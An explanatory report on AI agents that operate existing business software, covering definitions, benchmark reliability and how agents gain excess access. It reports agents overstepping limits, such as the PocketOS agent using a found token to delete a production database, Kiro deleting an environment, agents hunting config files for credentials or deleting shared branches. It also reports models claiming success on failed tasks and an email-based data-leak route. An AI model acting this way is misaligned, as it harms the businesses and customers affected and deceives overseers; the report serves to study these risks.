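# AI agents that run existing software: control, oversight and dependence

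## What is claimed about AI agents and existing software

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it plan, act through software tools, observe the result and repeat. Companies now connect agents to existing software such as databases, payment services, email, cloud platforms and ordinary websites. A person sets a goal, and the agent works towards it by moving from one system to the next, as people used to do themselves.

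Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, is a small-scale example of an AI agent using the same services that a human shopkeeper would. Andon Labs, a company that tests how autonomous AI systems behave in real settings, signed a three-year lease on the space and left nearly everything else to an agent named Luna. According to the trade site blooloop, the company gave Luna a corporate credit card, a phone number, email, internet access and a view through the security cameras. AI Directory reports that Luna, which runs on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6, found contractors through the review site Yelp, advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers.

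Andon Labs itself legally employs the two workers and guarantees their pay, Fortune (2026) reported. It calls the shop an experiment and expects no profit from it. The agent has managed the shop unevenly. It dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the policy it had written, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. At a Stockholm café that Andon Labs runs in a similar way, another agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to an account relayed by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

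People draw claims of very different strength from cases like this, and stating them needs a few terms.

### Terms

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent only if it repeats three steps (plan, act, observe). The report uses "plan" to mean that the system produces output we would associate with planning if a person had produced it. The word does not imply human-like understanding.

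A language model can only produce text, so something else must carry out its actions. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes how the model writes a request that names a tool and supplies the inputs. The surrounding program, which holds the necessary passwords and keys, executes the request and can return the result to the model. A request of this kind to an outside system, such as a database query or a refund, is a tool call. Tool calls often go through an application programming interface (API), the set of commands through which one program can use another, but some agents instead operate the screens made for people.

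Orchestration means coordinating several software systems to complete one task. The clothing company Levi Strauss has built specialised agents for human resources, finance, IT and retail operations and is now connecting them into one interface, according to PYMNTS's *Super Agents Are Connecting What Enterprise Software Kept Separate* (2026). Work that involves several departments would otherwise pass through each department's system in turn.

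Control is the ability of the people responsible for an agent to set limits on it, stop it and correct what it has done. Oversight is people monitoring, approving, correcting or overriding what the agent does. One can exist without much of the other. For example, a manager may read every email an agent sends but have no quick way to halt it. An organisation depends on its agents for a task if it could not do the task acceptably without them.

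### How agents differ from earlier automation

Companies automated work across several systems long before language models. A scheduled script runs the same commands at a set time, for example to copy the day's sales into an accounting database every midnight. In Weber's description, workflow software lets trained staff assemble a process from prefabricated blocks on a screen. An event or a schedule then starts the process, which runs unattended. Robotic process automation (RPA) can also operate software made for people. Its robots either call APIs or imitate a user's clicks and typing. *ProAgent* (2023) explains that RPA struggles with tasks that need decisions along the way because its robots follow rules written by hand.

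Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, a white paper for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, argue that AI agents differ from earlier automated systems because nobody can list all their possible actions in advance. Trading bots and ad-buying platforms often had feedback loops and a memory of past transactions too, but they pursued a fixed objective with a tightly bounded set of actions. An observer could therefore mostly list, at the time of design, what the system might do and how it might fail. An agent receives a goal, which may be ambiguous, breaks it into smaller tasks, picks tools and revises the plan as results come in. Tang and Saadé note that internet routing has long used probabilistic methods, so they consider unpredictability new only in the decision about what to do next.

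When an AI agent runs software, a mistake in its reasoning becomes a mistaken action. Tang and Saadé give the example of an agent that reallocates servers exactly as it planned but breaks an internal policy, because the plan favours one department's work over another's. Every step succeeds, and the changes take effect before anyone notices the problem.

Designers can still list an agent's tools, and the list may be short, but they cannot practically list every way the agent might combine them. An agent that has ten tools and takes ten steps can call them in ten billion different sequences, not counting the inputs, which may be free text. Luna's tools can be listed in one sentence, but a credit card and a web browser are enough for it to buy most of what a shop could buy.

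A language model can also be part of a process with fixed steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, an engineering guide from December 2024, distinguishes workflows from agents in a way that much of the later literature has adopted. In a workflow, models and tools follow "predefined code paths", while in an agent the model directs its own steps and tool use. Suppose a customer emails to ask for a refund. A workflow always has a model classify the email, then looks up the order, applies the refund rule and has a model draft the reply. An agent is given the goal and the tools, and might look up the order, find an earlier complaint, query the courier's system and offer a replacement instead.

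By this test, many products called "agents" are workflows. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners responsible for 86 systems in live or pilot use (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). In 16 of the 20 cases, the developers had fixed the sequence of tasks. One system, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and the model can choose how to proceed only within each step. One team let its agent explore without such constraints, but only in an isolated test environment. In the survey, 68% of systems ran at most ten steps before a person had to intervene.

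The developers chose this deliberately, giving up some capability for more predictable behaviour. Anthropic similarly advises building the simplest thing that works, because agents cost more and their errors can compound. Loose use of the word "agent" explains the rest. Willison, in a post also titled *Building effective agents*, complained that most people who say "agent" assume everyone shares their definition. Weber uses the word for any component that responds to a prompt, with or without tools. By that definition, a fixed workflow contains an agent if one of its blocks uses a model to summarise an email. Several established workflow platforms now sell such blocks.

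Vendors' use of the word "agent" may be becoming more accurate. In a survey of 22 systems, Weber found that "copilot" usually meant a product whose user confirms each step, while the vendors' more recent move to "agent" coincided with software that plans several steps and shows the user only the outcome. Pan and colleagues' figures describe 2025, and a count made today could well differ.

### Three claims and the evidence they need

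The most modest claim is that agents can coordinate existing systems. A single working example, such as Luna, is enough to show that this is possible. *We built an AI agent for ServiceNow* (King and Mendis, 2026) describes another, for a platform on which companies manage their IT services. That agent first worked through browser screens and later called APIs through the Model Context Protocol, a common format through which agents discover and call outside tools and data. Showing that agents do this well enough to rely on requires completion rates on real tasks, over repeated attempts. *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a completion rate of about one in four on a UC Berkeley benchmark, though developers have released newer models since. The next section covers reliability in more detail.

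A bolder claim is that agents will become the main way organisations use software. Establishing this would require measuring the share of work in software that is done through agents, over years and across many organisations, and finding signs that staff have stopped opening the applications themselves. A demonstration cannot establish it. The measurements would also have to separate agents from workflows, because otherwise they might show only that companies are continuing to automate work.

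The last claim is that an AI could have large effects without machines or infrastructure of its own, because the machinery already exists. Luna's case supports a small version of this claim. The agent has no body, so it hired people through services open to anyone. But a company signed the lease and legally employs the staff, and Luna would have had no shop to run without a human organisation behind it. Assessing the large version would require knowing what access real agents have, what the systems they can access are able to do, and whether the checks in those systems are effective against an agent.

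Tang and Saadé give one reason to take the large version of the claim seriously. Tools that each carry little risk can, in sequence, permit something riskier than any of them, and the sequence may finish before a person can step in. They compare this to the Flash Crash of 2010, in which high-frequency trading programs set off a sell-off that briefly erased about $1 trillion in market value. Software did have an enormous effect through an existing market in that case, but it was of the older, bounded kind, so effects on this scale do not require agents. The market also stabilised within minutes. A later section weighs the argument that agents could cause a catastrophe.

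### Nadella's forecast and the case against it

The best-known statement of the adoption claim comes from Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, who made it on the BG2 podcast. *Microsoft CEO* (Fisher, 2024) reported it in December 2024, and Windows Central's *Hey, why do I need Excel?* transcribes the passage. Nadella said business applications are "essentially CRUD databases with a bunch of business logic". CRUD stands for create, read, update and delete, the basic operations on stored records. Business logic means the rules built on top of these operations, such as who may approve an invoice. Nadella expected all these rules to move to agents, which would update several databases regardless of whose products they were. He expected companies to start replacing the databases too once the rules had moved, and the notion of a business application to "collapse".

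Microsoft has an interest in this future, and Cloud Wars read the forecast mainly as an attempt to position the company for it. That is a reason to be cautious about the source, but it doesn't suggest the forecast is false.

A stronger objection is that Nadella himself has since retreated substantially from his 2024 argument, which depended on business logic leaving the applications. In Latent Space's *Satya Nadella* (2026), an interview at Microsoft's Build conference, he argued that the data models beneath business applications are worth keeping ("my general ledger better be a general ledger"). He wanted to keep existing business logic too, and spoke of unbundling applications and repackaging the parts. He still predicted a change in who operates the software. He thought agents might come to use Microsoft 365, the company's office suite, more than people do, and said that Microsoft must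 redesign parts of it because what serves a person's mailbox cannot serve an agent. Existing infrastructure may therefore need substantial rebuilding before agents can use it at that scale. *Enterprise software is becoming invisible as AI agents take over the interface* (Sandle, 2026) makes a similarly reduced prediction, that by 2027 the familiar business application may increasingly recede into the background.

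One argument against even the reduced forecast starts with cost. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, built two systems to fetch mammography and breast ultrasound reports from a laboratory's web portal, a task the physician in charge had previously done by hand. One used conventional robotic process automation (RPA), and the other was an agent that operated the browser. Each system processed the reports of the same 69 patients twice, a week apart.

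| | RPA | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

Deciding the steps afresh each time has no benefit if a task repeats and the screens stay the same. The test was narrow, however. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small model from 2025, and the portal's interface was stable, so the trial did not cover the case where agents should do better, which is when a redesigned page breaks the script. Even in that case, an agent need not run the process from day to day. Schulz and colleagues describe earlier work in which a language model wrote the extraction code once and ordinary software then ran it without the model. An organisation could use AI heavily in this way and still do most of its routine work through scripts.

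The disagreement is over how much of an organisation's work is stable and repetitive, and how much varies from case to case. There is little evidence on this. King and Mendis found that their agent was useful for a narrower range of work than they had assumed when planning it. Pan and colleagues, on the other hand, report that 83% of the practitioners who had evaluated alternatives preferred the agent to conventional software or human work. That figure is unsurprising, because these practitioners had already put an agent into use. A survey of agent builders also cannot measure what share of all software use passes through agents. For now, the adoption claim is a forecast with some early evidence in its favour.

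### The questions the claims raise

An organisation faces the consequences of the forecast as soon as it connects its first agent to a working system, whether or not it accepts the forecast. If Luna starts ordering stock that the shop cannot pay for, who can limit what the agent does and stop it, and would stopping it cancel the orders already placed? Who can understand what it is doing in time to intervene, when nobody wrote down the steps beforehand? If the model behind it goes offline one morning, who knows which suppliers are owed money and who was due to open the shop?

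## How an agent operates other systems, and how reliably

Whether people can follow an agent's work, stop it or take over from it depends partly on how the agent accesses the systems it runs and how often it operates them correctly.

### The loop and its parts

When an agent handles a customer's complaint, for example, its model might write a short plan and request a first tool call to look up the order. The surrounding program adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and the model then requests another call, changes the plan or stops. At the tenth step, the model can use only its training and the text that has built up over the first nine.

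Reid and colleagues split the program around the model into two parts. The harness runs the loop and can pause it for a person's approval. The scaffold is software that gives the model particular tools, memory or help with planning. Much of what an agent can do depends on these parts rather than on the model. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) notes that ChatGPT, for example, can open a user's Google Drive only through a Drive tool, a web browser with the user's Google login, or a tool that runs code with an access token. A user who wants to keep the agent out of those files has to account for all three.

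The text of the task so far serves as the agent's short-term memory. A model can read only a limited amount at once, so on a long job the program has to shorten or drop older material, and an instruction from the start of the task may be lost. For long-term memory, the program saves notes to a file or database and retrieves them later. Either kind of memory can be out of date. An agent that recorded an hour ago that one item was left in stock may promise it to a customer after somebody else has bought it.

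An agent can also hand part of a task to another agent, called a subagent, which gets its own instructions and tools. The orchestrating agent hands out the work and decides which systems to call. Splitting the work keeps each agent's text short and lets several parts run at once. But the orchestrating agent may see only the subagent's report. If a subagent wrongly reports that it has updated a record, the rest of the task continues as if the record had been updated. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for a model released in November 2026, reports that in the company's own tests on engineering work, the model could coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand.

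### Ways into an existing system

The most direct way for an agent to operate a system is through the system's own API. The agent's program needs a credential (a password, key or token) to prove to the system that it may act. The model needs documentation, because APIs differ between products. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), for instance, gave agents a folder of documentation to search alongside API access to three business platforms. API calls are fast and cheap, but this method fails if the system has no API, the API lacks the operation the task needs, or the agent cannot find the right command among hundreds.

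In *AutomationBench*, Shepard and Salimans (2026) measured how much having to search for commands affects agents' success. Their test, built at the automation company Zapier, has agents work across simulated business applications with about 500 API commands between them. The model Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 9.6% of the tasks when it had to search the raw API descriptions, 12.8% with ready-made actions based on Zapier's own, and 14.3% when it could see only the actions that the task needed. It still failed most of the tasks in that last case, so most of the difficulty was not in finding the right actions.

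The Model Context Protocol (MCP) puts a small program, an MCP server, between the agent and the existing system. The server gives the agent a list of tools, with a description of each and its inputs. The existing system needs no changes, but somebody has to write the server, keep it running and supply any credential it needs. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a finding by Mastouri and colleagues that 92% of MCP tools simply wrap an API. It also advises companies to check which operations a server offers, since there may be fewer than in the original product.

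Many public MCP servers do not work. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) tried to connect to 400 servers drawn at random from a census of 24,135. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange of messages, while 37.5% never started and 13.3% lacked credentials. The 195 servers that ran offered 2,766 tools, and no tool's description had a fatal format error. The problem therefore seems to be poor upkeep of the servers rather than a flaw in the standard. A company that picks its servers carefully should do better, although even in a hand-picked list only 66.7% connected.

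Agent-to-agent protocols connect one agent to another. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (Yang, Chai et al., 2025) describes Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) as suited to agents within one enterprise. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is meant for agents that connect over the open internet. With such a protocol, a shop's agent could have a courier's agent trace a parcel without being told which database the courier uses. This works only if the courier runs such an agent, and that agent still needs an API or a screen to reach the courier's software.

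Yang and colleagues rate protocols at least as highly as APIs and screens on every criterion they compare. One of the researchers belongs to the community behind ANP, itself a protocol, which is a reason for some caution about the ratings. The comparison is also slightly odd, since a protocol often carries requests to an API rather than replacing it.

An agent that operates a screen receives a screenshot or the code of a web page and responds with clicks and typing. The existing system needs to provide only a login, so this method works with old software that has no API. It can fail when a layout changes, when a site blocks automated visitors, or when the screen changes between the screenshot and the click. It is slower than an API call, but not necessarily slower than a person. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulations in which that model took roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0,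 a test of everyday and professional computer work, while an earlier model took about 75. People take a median of about 1.6 hours on the same tasks, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper that introduced the test.

### A missing parcel

A small online shop has connected an agent to five systems. A customer writes that an £80 pair of boots never arrived. The shop's policy is to send another pair if one is in stock, and otherwise to refund the customer and reorder the boots from the supplier. The agent makes five tool calls.

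| Step | Data sent | Data returned | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer record | Customer's email address | Order number, product code, payment reference | Token for reading customer records |
| Check the warehouse | Order number, product code | Parcel left nine days ago; no boots in stock | Token for reading warehouse data |
| Issue the refund | Payment reference, £80 | Refund number | Payment key that can issue refunds |
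| Reorder the boots | Product code, 10 pairs, delivery address | Purchase order number | Key to the shop's account with the supplier |
| Email the customer | Customer's email address, message | Confirmation of sending | Token for sending from the support address |

The first two calls only read data. The next two spend the shop's money, and nobody can take back the email once the customer has read it. The agent's credentials determine what it can do. The task requires a refund on one order, but the payment key may work for every order the shop has ever taken. The next section covers how credentials come to allow more than the task requires.

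Suppose the refund goes through but the reorder times out, meaning no reply arrives within, say, 30 seconds. The agent cannot tell whether the supplier's system never received the order, is still processing it, or accepted it but the reply got lost. If the agent sends the reorder again, the shop may buy 20 pairs. If the program restarts the whole task instead, the agent may issue the refund a second time, giving the customer £160 for an £80 pair of boots.

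Ordinary software has the same problem. The standard remedy is for the program to attach a unique reference to the request and reuse it for any retry. A system that supports this recognises the reference and returns the original result without acting again. Many payment services work this way, but a supplier's ordering system may not. In that case the agent should check the supplier's list of the shop's recent orders before it tries again. An order may be missing from the list because the supplier's system is still processing it, so the agent may have to wait or ask a person.

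A language model makes the remedy a little harder to apply. A script repeats exactly the same request, but a model writes the request again and may change the quantity or generate a new reference. The supplier's system would then treat it as a new order. It is therefore safer for the surrounding program, rather than the model, to create and store the references.

### How errors add up

The parcel task has only five steps. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, meaning that failure at one doesn't change the chance of failure at another. The probability that the first two steps both succeed is p × p, and the probability that all n succeed is pⁿ. The table's last column uses 318 steps, the average number of tool calls the model Claude Opus 4.7 made per task on OSWorld 2.0.

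| Success per step | 5 steps | 50 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 73% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 50-step task only about 61% of the time. If it makes a tenth as many errors, it can take on a task ten times as long with about the same chance of success.

Checking can bring a similar improvement without a better model. Suppose the program checks every step, catches a share d of the failures and retries each of those once. A step now succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)dp, where the second term is the chance that the first attempt fails, the program catches the failure and the retry succeeds. With p at 99%, catching 90% of failures raises the chance of finishing 50 steps from 61% to 95%, while catching half raises it to 78%. In the second case, unlimited retries would still leave the chance at 78%,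 because the program never retries a failure it has missed, so better checks help more than extra attempts.

This calculation assumes that a retry does no harm, which is false for the refund. It also assumes that a check can detect a failure. A rejected payment produces an error message, but an agent that updates the wrong customer's record gets a message that the update succeeded. The agent's own account of its work is also a weak check. Shepard and Salimans found that Claude Opus declared success in 72% of its failures, GPT 5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. Those were leading models in April 2026, and newer ones may report more accurately. On *OSWorld 2.0*, agents used under 7% of their budget to find and repair their own errors.

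Steps are also rarely independent. If the agent opens the record of another customer with the same surname, it will probably refund and email the wrong person, even though every call succeeds. A retry can fail for the same reason as the first attempt, such as the supplier's system being down or the model misreading the policy again. Retrying then helps much less than the formula implies.

Dependence between steps can also help an agent complete more tasks, because when failures cluster in some tasks, others have none. OSWorld 2.0 grades each task on about 27 checkpoints, and the best agent in the paper earned 54.8% of the available credit. If every checkpoint had been an independent trial with that chance of success, the agent would have completed fewer than one task in ten million, but it completed 20.6%. Multiplying the success rates of individual steps shows how quickly small error rates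 matter as tasks get longer, but it can't predict how a particular agent will do.

Average scores also leave out whether an agent succeeds at the same tasks each time. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability (success under given conditions) from reliability (success across repeated trials). An agent that averages 80% might complete the same 80% of its tasks every time, or it might complete any given task four times out of five. The first kind of agent is much easier to use because an organisation can learn which tasks not to give it.

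More capable models are not always more consistent. Princeton publishes a leaderboard that scores agents separately on accuracy and consistency. On a test of airline customer service, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash (71.8% against 59.0%), but their consistency scores were almost the same (0.74 and 0.75). The later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on both measures, at 82.1% and 0.81.

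### Test results in 2026

AutomationBench is the test closest to the parcel example. Each of its 657 private tasks sets up a small simulated company and gives the agent one request. The grading software checks only the data in the company's systems after the agent finishes. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes one task, in which the agent must mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. The customer database lists three companies with nearly identical names. A spreadsheet contains an old exchange rate and a new one, and the rule about whom to notify is in an email the agent must find. To pass, the agent must update the right record, send two correct emails and send nothing to three other teams.

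In April 2026 the best model completed 9.9% of the tasks. Anthropic's results table for Claude Fable 5.2 lists that model at 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%. Zapier's results by department include even newer models, and the best scores range from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations.

The April scores were low partly because Shepard and Salimans made tasks harder if models solved them too easily. On simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97%. Small models also scored roughly 80–100% on the main tasks when they had hints about which commands to call and what kind of inputs to use. These models therefore had more trouble working out what to do and where to look than carrying it out.

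The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the same private tasks with partial credit. It separates the objectives an agent must achieve from guardrails, the business rules it must not break. Its *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (July 2026) reports that every model in the first round broke some rules, averaging between 0.46 and 1.26 violations per task. On the firm's current leaderboard, *AutomationBench-AA*, the best models achieve 94% of objectives, but the top score is 79.3% once violations are counted. Several small models have no violations, but an agent that does nothing would also have none.

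Gemini 4 Carbon is one of the models that achieve 94% of objectives, but it completes only 53.9% of whole tasks. This gap is not surprising, because an agent with an independent 94% chance of achieving each of ten objectives would achieve all ten 54% of the time. The close match is partly luck, since objectives are not really independent and breaking a rule also fails a task. The lower figure usually matters more to a business, because somebody has to find and finish the incomplete work.

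Agents that work through a screen show a similar gap. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that use desktop software and 31 simulated websites, including email, banking and team chat. In one task, the agent files an expense claim on an old reimbursement site. It has to extract the amount from messy receipts, find evidence of the order in email and bank records, and adjust when a new message changes the task halfway through. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks in June 2026, although it had scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, where the median task takes a person about two minutes. The agents handled clicking and coding well but failed because they lost track of instructions, missed information that arrived during the task, or guessed when they could have asked the user.

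Scores for computer use have risen since then. Anthropic reports 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1, a later version. That score includes credit for partly finished tasks and covers only an offline set, so it is not comparable with the 20.6%.

Agents do better on shorter tasks with several tools. MCP-Atlas, a test from the data company Scale AI, has 1,000 tasks that use 36 MCP servers with 220 tools. Each task needs three to six tool calls, and the best model passes 83.6% of the tasks. In April 2026 Scale AI raised the limit on calls and added automatic retries for temporary tool errors, so the score measures the model together with the program that handles those errors.

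Longer professional work remains harder. Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* tests agents on long tasks across the applications that professional-services firms use. Qwen4 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, leads with 59.1% on a single attempt, and the next model scores 47.1%.

In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an agent's finished project with a paid professional's, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic now reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Agents still fall short of the professional's standard on most projects, but any judgement about what they cannot do may be out of date within months.

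### What people use agents for

Data on actual use are older than the test results. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls, while business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent. The sample probably overstates the share of software work, because a coding agent may edit files hundreds of times in one task while a customer-service agent makes a handful of calls. It also covers only one company's models.

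Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied 177,436 public MCP tools from November 2024 to February 2026. Tools for software development and other IT work made up 67% of the total and 90% of downloads. On Smithery, a registry that records use more directly, their share of use was 80%. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because they count installations rather than calls and miss servers that run remotely. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download data, and cautions that the figures may mostly reflect which tools developers are trying out.

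Public tools can still be an early sign of wider use. An unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their own products. Companies are also building MCP servers for their own software. Servers from established businesses such as PayPal, Stripe and Google provided fewer than 5% of the tools in Stein's collection but received 45 million of the 78 million downloads.

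Stein also used a language model to sort the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent. Human reviewers agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time. Tools that change things made up 36% of the collection, and their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Most tools that change things support tasks of medium importance, such as editing files, but some can make financial transactions.

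Tools that can change things do not always make permanent changes. In a sample of just under a million tool calls, Anthropic judged 0.8%, or about 8,000, to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic used a model to make these judgements and could not see what happened in its customers' systems afterwards.

Estimates of how far agent use has spread differ depending on whether they count tools, calls or organisations. In a hand-sorted collection of MCP servers, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) classed only 29% as developer tools, with design at 18% and data management at 17%. Stein reports that 74.6% of the 67 deployed agents in the AI Agent Index specialised in software engineering or computer use. That figure does not isolate software work, because an agent that operates a computer might be doing work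 in any field. Pan and colleagues' survey of practitioners found agents in technology (48%), finance and banking (44%) and corporate services (42%), with some respondents naming more than one field. Many industries therefore use agents to some extent, but most of the measured activity is still in software.

Reid and colleagues suggest this is because a program can test code automatically, so errors surface quickly and developers can use the results to train better models. A legal document, by contrast, needs a qualified person to check it. If they are right, agents should spread first to office work that software can check, such as matching invoices to payments, and more slowly to work that depends on expert judgement.

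The lag outside software may also have narrowed. Anthropic's and Stein's data both end in early 2026, when the best models failed about nine in ten AutomationBench tasks, so companies had good reason not to give agents such work. The best models now complete more than half of those tasks, but there are no comparable figures yet on how companies have responded.

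## How agents gain more access than anyone intended

An agent often has too much access from the day somebody connects it, because a broad credential is quicker to set up than a narrow one. For example, a shop's agent may get a payment key that works for every order. An agent can also gain access while it works, by finding another credential, interpreting its instructions too broadly, or following instructions that an outsider has planted.

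### Where an agent's authority comes from

A system generally checks the credential sent with a request and carries out the request if the credential allows it. The simplest way to give an agent a credential is to let it use a person's login, for example in a browser where a shop's owner has already signed in. The agent can then do everything the owner can, and the system records its actions as the owner's.

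A company can instead create a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Several programs often share one, so the account must have every permission that any of them needs. If the refund agent shares an account with a script that only counts stock, the script can issue refunds too.

The third option is a delegated token. A person signs in to a service and allows another program to act there on their behalf, within stated limits. Many services do this through a standard called OAuth, which is used for the screens where people approve an app's access to their calendar. A delegated token gives narrow access only if the service offers narrow permissions and the person picks them. Many of these tokens also work for anyone who holds them.

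Tokens for the same service can grant very different levels of access. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes the options at Railway, the cloud hosting company where he works. An account token gives access to everything the customer has there. A workspace token is limited to one team's area, and a project token to a single project or one environment within it, such as the copy used for testing. OAuth tokens carry only the permissions a user has granted.

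Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access needed for its current task. Companies often break this rule for their employees without much harm. A bookkeeper whose login could delete the customer database has no reason to do so, and would probably stop if a warning appeared. The company relies on the bookkeeper's judgement as well as its access controls, and only the access controls remain when an agent takes over the login.

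Abdelwahab argues that agents act faster and take more steps than people, and may not distinguish a test copy of a database from one that keeps a business running. He adds that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and can make things worse. He wrote this days after a customer's agent had deleted a database through Railway's API, so he had a motive to dwell on agents' failings. Anthropic's records of its own agents, described below, support much of what he says.

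Like tools, permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the shop's agent can read customer records, read incoming email and send replies. Each permission is reasonable for a support agent, but together they let a stranger's email lead the agent to look up other customers' addresses and send them out. Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send messages out the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of leak, although the agent could still damage records. Administrators can easily miss the combination because they usually approve permissions one at a time, often in different products.

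### Permissions inherited from an engineer

In December 2025 an Amazon cloud service stopped working in one region while engineers were using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Financial Times and Amazon have given different accounts of the cause.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a newspaper report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and these engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. The newspaper also reported an incident involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer.

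Amazon blames a role (a set of permissions) that someone had misconfigured. It says the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. No customer contacted the company about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, and it denies that a second event affected its cloud business.

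Despite the dispute, in both accounts an engineer had too much access and the agent inherited it. Amazon does not address in its published reply whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. The incident was small in both accounts. By contrast, an outage at the same cloud business two months earlier disrupted apps such as Reddit and Snapchat, as Reuters noted.

Amazon afterwards required peer review for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use. According to The Decoder, this seems inconsistent with the claim that user error was to blame. The requirement is weak evidence either way, because a second reviewer can catch a person's mistake as well as an agent's.

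### Credentials found along the way

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The company's founder, Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

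The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed deleting volumes, including the one that held the production database. In nine seconds, a single API call deleted that volume and, as far as Crane could see, its backups.

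Rental companies had customers arriving to collect cars the next morning and no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. He wrote his post before Railway, which hosted the database, recovered the data. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) reports that Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and that its chief executive said his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane.

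Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited permissions. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full permissions and that nothing warned him of this when he created his. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but he conceded that the process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. By either account, PocketOS did not know what its token could do.

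The agent also lacked a protection that a person would probably have had. Railway's dashboard, the screen its customers normally use, kept deleted volumes for 48 hours so that customers could undo the deletion. The older API route that the agent used deleted them immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user had not requested, and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model composes such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did. According to Crane, the rules it listed did match the written instructions for the product and the project, which had not stopped the deletion.

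Other agents have searched for credentials in a similar way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens. The example is adapted from the company's log of incidents. Security specialists use the term privilege escalation for a user or program gaining more access than it was meant to have. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, lists this among the risks of AI agents.

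### Reading too much into an instruction

An agent can also exceed its authority with a credential it is supposed to use. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of some code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to a colleague, and tried to delete it.

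Anthropic calls agents like these overeager. They pursue the user's goal, but take steps the user would not have approved. Access controls cannot easily prevent this, because they specify what a user may do, not what the user meant by a particular request. Anthropic's examples show that the problem occurs, but not how often.

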